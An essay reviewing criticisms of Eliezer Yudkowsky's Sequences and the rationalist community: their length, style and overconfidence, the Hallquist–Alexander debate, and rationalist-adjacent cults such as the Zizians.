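In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), Scott Alexander estimates that the Sequences contain between 500,000 and a million words, compared with 454,000 for *The Lord of the Rings*. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 33 to 67 hours.

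A drawback of the fables and dialogues is that the writer decides what everybody says. Yudkowsky made the visitor on the cliff a fool, and a philosopher who rejects the shepherd's theory of truth would give better answers. Yudkowsky knew about this sort of danger, and in October 2007 he wrote an essay against treating events in fiction as evidence. The story about the sheep explains his view well, but a reader may finish it thinking she has heard the other side.

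### "Rat Traps"

Sheon Han, a former fan, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms of the style in *Rat Traps* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. He recalls discovering the rationalist blogs in 2015 and starting the Sequences with *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. He found the blogs "frequently insightful, sometimes obvious, often annoying and rather pompous", and more open about their writers' feelings than he expected. He admired how Yudkowsky's arguments could fall into place like dominoes, and credited him with getting strangers on the internet to read about difficult subjects. He also liked that people in the community could choose their opinions one at a time instead of accepting a political package.

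He later got bored as words such as "updating", "inferential distance" and "Bayesian" spread through the blogs and then through Silicon Valley, and he thought constant repetition had made them meaningless. He blames the people who parroted the terms more than those who coined them. But anyone who coins a term to help readers notice a mistake risks having others use it without thinking. Yudkowsky calls phrases that people repeat without having examined them "cached thoughts".

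Han's example of condescension is a post by Yudkowsky about universal basic income, the policy of paying everyone a regular sum. The post opens with a 181-word paragraph in which unnamed friends ask exactly the question he wants to answer. He calls their question sensible and answers it with a story about an imaginary country called Anoxistan.

Han says that Yudkowsky hardly engages with the research on basic income in that post. He complains more broadly that rationalist bloggers cite one another and draw on the same few admired books, such as James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which they often read carelessly. He also thinks they write for people who already share their vocabulary. He argues that this defeats their purpose, because readers resist being persuaded in somebody else's dialect and a fresh phrase can make them take in a truth they had stopped noticing. He contrasts, for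 example, "Fame can change you" with "Celebrity is a mask that eats into the face."

Most of Han's evidence comes from long after the Sequences. He analyses two posts from 2024 and forgives the earlier essays as the work of a man in his twenties. The charge of thin scholarship does apply to the Sequences, though. In his essays on free will, for example, Yudkowsky coins the name "requiredism" for the view that people can only make real choices if their decisions have causes, which the philosopher R. E. Hobart had defended in 1934. This doesn't harm readers who only want to understand the idea, but those who don't know that philosophers have discussed it for decades won't look for the objections. Yudkowsky also never corrected the psychology essays that relied on research that later failed to replicate.

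### Length and rudeness

The second post Han analyses is an invented dialogue of about 7,700 words, twice as long as his own essay. After reading it, he found that the top comment quoted one paragraph that summarised most of the dialogue. The commenter wasn't sure the rest said enough to justify the length.

Defenders of the Sequences reply that anybody can finish them in under a year by reading one essay a day. A selection of fifty highlights is also available. When one sceptic suggested reading Yudkowsky's sources instead, such as Jaynes on probability and a book about forecasting, another reader answered that the suggested list covered less than half of the ideas. Both may be right, since a reader who wants probability theory will learn it better from Jaynes, but Jaynes has nothing to teach about doubting a religion.

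In his 2015 preface to the book, Yudkowsky partly defends the length, writing that seeing the same thing from a dozen angles "can sometimes convey a glimpse of the central rhythm". But he ranks poor organisation as his fourth-largest mistake, after the three about practice, abstract examples and neglect of action. He thinks he should, much earlier, have made it easier to read the posts in order. Bensinger partly fixed this by rearranging them for the book.

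Yudkowsky's fifth mistake was rudeness. He made a point of calling ideas stupid when he thought they were, although he says he always gave his arguments first. He reasoned that if everybody is polite about homeopathy, people conclude that they will lose no status by believing in it, and that a comedian's derision can sometimes make them reconsider. He still sees some truth in this, but by 2015 he worried more about building communities in which outsiders with unpopular views can expect "open mockery and contempt". He was glad that his readers had mostly not used his rhetoric to bully anyone, and thought Alexander's kinder example might deserve some of the credit.

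Yudkowsky's own essays contain another reason to be polite. He advises people to make the prospect of being wrong less frightening before they look at the evidence. A believer in homeopathy who will look stupid if she changes her mind has a strong motive to keep finding reasons not to.

### Whether Yudkowsky follows his own advice

A more serious criticism is that Yudkowsky, who teaches people to hold their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, doesn't do so himself. A philosophy undergraduate who had read him devotedly at school put this forcefully in an attack he wrote for an online forum of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that Yudkowsky sounded persuasive on subjects the student knew nothing about, and unreasonable on nearly every subject he did know. He excepted Yudkowsky's advice on how to reason. (He later decided that his tone had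 been needlessly hostile and rewrote much of the piece.)

His first example concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that match a person atom for atom but have no inner experience. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if such beings are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical. In an essay in the Sequences, Yudkowsky treats this view as the theory that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. He objects that, if so, people's talk about consciousness would fit what they experience only by an astonishing coincidence.

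Chalmers replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had refuted the wrong theory, because a philosopher can believe that consciousness moves some of the atoms in the brain and still imagine a world where something else moves them in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that a zombie has to contain everything that causes a person's behaviour, so if consciousness is one of the causes, removing it would change the behaviour. The student thought this was a feeble excuse for a basic misunderstanding. He was angrier that Yudkowsky had used the unsettled debate about zombies to dismiss academic philosophy as too slow.

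The other two examples come from outside the Sequences. In a Facebook debate, Yudkowsky said that pigs are almost certainly not conscious, although most scientists who study the question think all mammals are. He also developed a decision theory with his colleague Nate Soares. Under this theory, people should choose as if they were also deciding what anyone who reasons as they do will choose, and what anyone predicting their behaviour has already predicted. Critics object that following it sometimes means accepting a pointless loss. For example, a woman who is already being blackmailed may have to refuse to pay one dollar to keep her worst secrets private, because people who refuse are hardly ever blackmailed.

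A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness partly defended Yudkowsky. The commenter agreed that he was wrong about zombies, but called the mistake subtle, and said that many philosophers think the possibility of zombies does lead to the theory Yudkowsky attacked, given some further plausible assumptions. A few serious philosophers have doubted that animals are conscious. Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the decision theory paper for a journal and disagreed with it, thought it might be publishable after revision. Soares and a philosophy professor later defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the best in the field. The commenter considered that an exceptional result for people with no formal training.

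Another commenter objected that three examples from a long career can't show that Yudkowsky is often wrong. Someone with firm opinions on a hundred disputed questions could be right about ninety and still give critics ten mistakes to cite. The student's supporters answered that the three examples concern subjects Yudkowsky is known for. Nobody in the exchange could say how often he is wrong, but the philosopher who defended him also thought he was far too confident on all three subjects.

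Ben Garfinkel took a more systematic approach in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), which collects Yudkowsky's past predictions. Until about 1999, when he was around twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. In 2001, he predicted that his team would probably build a superintelligent machine between 2008 and 2010. After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or argue for it more explicitly.

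Both predictions are older than the Sequences, and in some of the essays Yudkowsky admits his early mistakes. He describes, for instance, how he once assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be moral, and how he came to give this up. A list of his forecasts with a probability for each would be a better test than these essays, because anyone could then compare his confidence with his results. His critics complain that he seldom gives probabilities.

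### Hallquist and Alexander

The same argument had already taken place in 2015, about science. Topher Hallquist, a blogger who wrote about the philosophy of religion, accused the LessWrong community of being "against scientific rationality" and having "crackpot tendencies". In *Contra Hallquist*, Alexander quotes him at length and replies point by point. Alexander first concedes that he finds Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time". When he told Yudkowsky this, Yudkowsky referred him to an essay arguing that people who keep track of their uncertainty privately needn't worry much about announcing it. Alexander was unimpressed, and readers have a practical reason to agree with him, since they can't see the uncertainty that Yudkowsky tracks privately.

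Alexander has the better case on several points. Hallquist thought Yudkowsky should have sent readers to physicists who disagree with him about quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky favours the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Alexander found that Yudkowsky had warned readers in the first essay of the series that many scientists dispute his approach, and had told them in a comment to check a textbook and ask a physicist they trust. But Hallquist also quotes Yudkowsky asking whether readers still believe in "quantum 'collapse' fairies" or are smarter than that, which does little to encourage them to check.

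Hallquist also wrote that Yudkowsky was sure cryonics would work. In fact, Yudkowsky put the chance that the basic technology works at 80 to 90 per cent, but treated the survival of humanity until somebody could use it as a separate and much weaker link. He refused to put a number on that. Alexander guessed 10 per cent for this link and 75 per cent for the survival of the companies that store the bodies:

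0.9 × 0.75 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

That is between Robin Hanson's 6 per cent and the 12 per cent average among LessWrong survey respondents who had signed up. Two of the three numbers are Alexander's own, so the calculation shows only that someone can be very confident about one step and still doubt the whole, not what Yudkowsky believed. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was overconfident about the first step.

Alexander is less convincing about diet. Yudkowsky had written that dietary scientists killed millions of people by ignoring their own evidence, citing the journalist Gary Taubes. Alexander thinks that about half of Taubes's claims are wrong and only a quarter are both right and little known. He still defends "millions", arguing that obesity kills about 370,000 people a year and that official guidelines gave bad advice for thirty years. If the advice made obesity 10 per cent worse, that would be 37,000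 extra deaths a year, or about 1.1 million in all. That total is closer to one million than to several million, and the 10 per cent is a guess.

Hallquist and Alexander have a more basic disagreement about the value of rationality without expertise. Hallquist says that dropping the rules of science because a perfect reasoner wouldn't need them is like abolishing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. Alexander replies with his experience as a psychiatrist in training. While a patient waited for advice, he would ask two of the most respected psychiatrists in his state the same question about a drug and get opposite answers. Each man was sure the research supported him. "I don't want to defy experts, I want to give experts better tools," Alexander writes, and he calls the Sequences "a cry for textbooks" on clear thinking.

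This is a good reply for cases in which experts disagree or have no answer, but it is more modest than Yudkowsky, who set out to defy philosophers of mind and many physicists. The man who ran LessWrong's reading group for the book came to partly share Hallquist's worry. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, he describes listening to talks by thinkers with contrasting views and concluding that the philosophical ones made larger and more damaging mistakes than people working on scientific or engineering problems. He blamed the Sequences for teaching readers, by example, to reach conclusions without empirical evidence. By 2018 Alexander himself was reporting, in *The Craft And The Codex*, that many rationalists felt they had made the least progress in the art of rationality.

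### A small readership with influential members

Some critics complain that the essays reach only a narrow group, others that this group has too much power, and Han makes both complaints. He describes a closed circle of blogs that his well-read friends had never heard of, but says the genre has an "outsized influence in Silicon Valley". He writes that anyone following the blogs closely could have watched the current moment in AI take shape, including the group that later founded the AI company Anthropic.

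Surveys give a partial picture of this readership. In the 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, about 35 per cent called themselves liberal, 30 per cent social democratic and 20 per cent libertarian. Han uses these figures to counter the community's reputation for libertarianism. In an earlier community survey that Alexander cites, about 20 per cent of those over thirty had a PhD, compared with roughly 2 per cent of American adults. Both surveys cover only people who chose to answer, and many of Alexander's readers may never have read any of the Sequences.

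Han's two complaints are compatible, because a few thousand highly educated people can have great influence if some of them run important companies. Their vocabulary then becomes more of a problem, since outsiders have to learn it before they can question a decision. Nobody seems to have measured this influence, and it is hard to judge from vocabulary, because an engineer who says "updating" may have read all 333 essays or picked up the word in a meeting.

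The student who criticized Yudkowsky worried mostly about people deferring to him. The student had heard many people say they ate meat because of Yudkowsky's opinion about animal minds, and he thought many others expected to die before forty because of Yudkowsky's opinion about AI. If the student is right, these readers adopted Yudkowsky's conclusions without the habit of checking them.

### The charge of cultishness

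LessWrong users keep a page called *Criticisms of the rationalist movement*. The first criticism it lists is that the site is a cult led by Yudkowsky. The page includes the word "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter shifted thirteen places in the alphabet. It also mentions neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that critics often associate with the community, although Yudkowsky and Alexander have both argued against neoreaction.

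Alexander answers critics of this kind in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017). He compares them to people who have never read any economics and accuse economists of thinking everybody is perfectly rational. A writer in The New Atlantis had accused the new rationalists of claiming "unabashedly to perfect the practice of rationality". Alexander says rationalists know they are fallible and prefer to be called "aspiring rationalists". He accepts that earlier movements to remake the world by reason left a trail of skulls. He says his own community has studied these failures and tries to do the opposite, though he expects it to make new mistakes.

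The first commenter accused Alexander of attacking a straw man, and Alexander replied that people really had made the criticism he described. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky wanted to be pope and the community wanted to let him. Someone else thought that claim had been much truer between 2010 and 2012.

Readers of the Sequences should recognise a gap in Alexander's argument, because a community can study the history of cults carefully and still produce one. The members of Kahneman's textbook team studied errors of judgment for a living, and they still carried on after hearing how badly similar projects had gone.

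Some members of the community formed groups that looked very much like cults. The best known is the Zizians, a small group of vegan radicals. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, an Associated Press report (Ramer, 2026), links them to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on the group's landlord in California, and the landlord was later killed. A couple in Pennsylvania died in a shooting at their home, and a shootout in Vermont in January 2025 killed a border patrol agent and another member. In June 2026, prosecutors charged the couple's daughter, Michelle Zajko, with their murder. She denies any involvement. Authorities describe Jack LaSota, who uses the name Ziz, as the group's leader. Fenton (2026) reported in November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that LaSota would defend herself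 in a federal gun case.

In *The Zizians and the Rationalist death* (2025), Max Read calls rationalism a breeding ground for groups like the Zizians. He counts "at least six murders", but two of the six dead belonged to the group. The writer Ian Leslie points out that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians.

The most informative account comes from inside the community. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, who counts perhaps half a dozen such groups, interviewed ten people connected with them, including some personal friends. One group was Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of its teams held debugging sessions lasting many hours, and some researchers came to believe in demons, a term that had started as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from one person to another. Another was Black Lotus,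 a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader taught his followers to find a selfish motive behind everything outsiders did.

Brennan puts some of the blame on the Sequences. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky implicitly promises that people who learn the art of thinking better can solve all their problems and help decide the future of humanity, which attracts people in serious trouble who want a trustworthy authority to fix them. Several interviewees said that the essays supply the raw material for a cult. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky shows little interest in running one, however, since he keeps his distance from community projects and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

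Brennan also argues that two habits rationalists admire become dangerous together: acting on the full implications of whatever argument has convinced them, and being willing to break rules to reach a goal. Somebody who does both can do harm if the argument is wrong. People who distrust ordinary experts and discover that they can't do better alone may also look for a wiser guide. As Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

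On this account, the Zizians turned violent because they sincerely believed an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. Isolation can't explain everything, since the man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

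Yudkowsky warns directly against most of this in the essays. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", from December 2007, he argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless its members constantly resist, however good the goal is. He compares this to a cool house in summer, which warms up once the air conditioning stops. He adds that calling the cause "rationality" no more protects the group than a sign saying "Cold!" would keep the house cool.

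In essays from 2008, he also tells readers not to do wrong for the sake of a greater good, however convincing the argument looks, because human minds are too good at inventing such arguments. For example, a person shouldn't rob a bank even if she means to give the money to charity. His decision theory recommends refusing to pay some blackmailers, which is very different from attacking them.

But Yudkowsky also wrote essays urging readers to make extraordinary efforts and attempt the impossible, and Brennan thinks his early work overemphasized the lone hero defying an uncaring world. Someone who wants to be that hero may remember those essays better than the warnings. The book's arrangement doesn't help, because the rule about robbing banks comes only in the fifth of its six books.

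Rationalists may not be unusually prone to cults. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they are only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people, and nobody has counted cults in comparable communities. Brennan has better evidence on what separates the healthy groups from the harmful ones. People at Benton House, an early rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job. Those in the harmful groups remembered ten-hour conversations about one another's feelings, with no outside results to judge their progress by.

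Brennan advises maintaining friendships outside the community, keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and trusting a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it ends in hurting somebody. The last point applies the rule in *Burdensome Details* to arguments, since every added step is another chance to go wrong.
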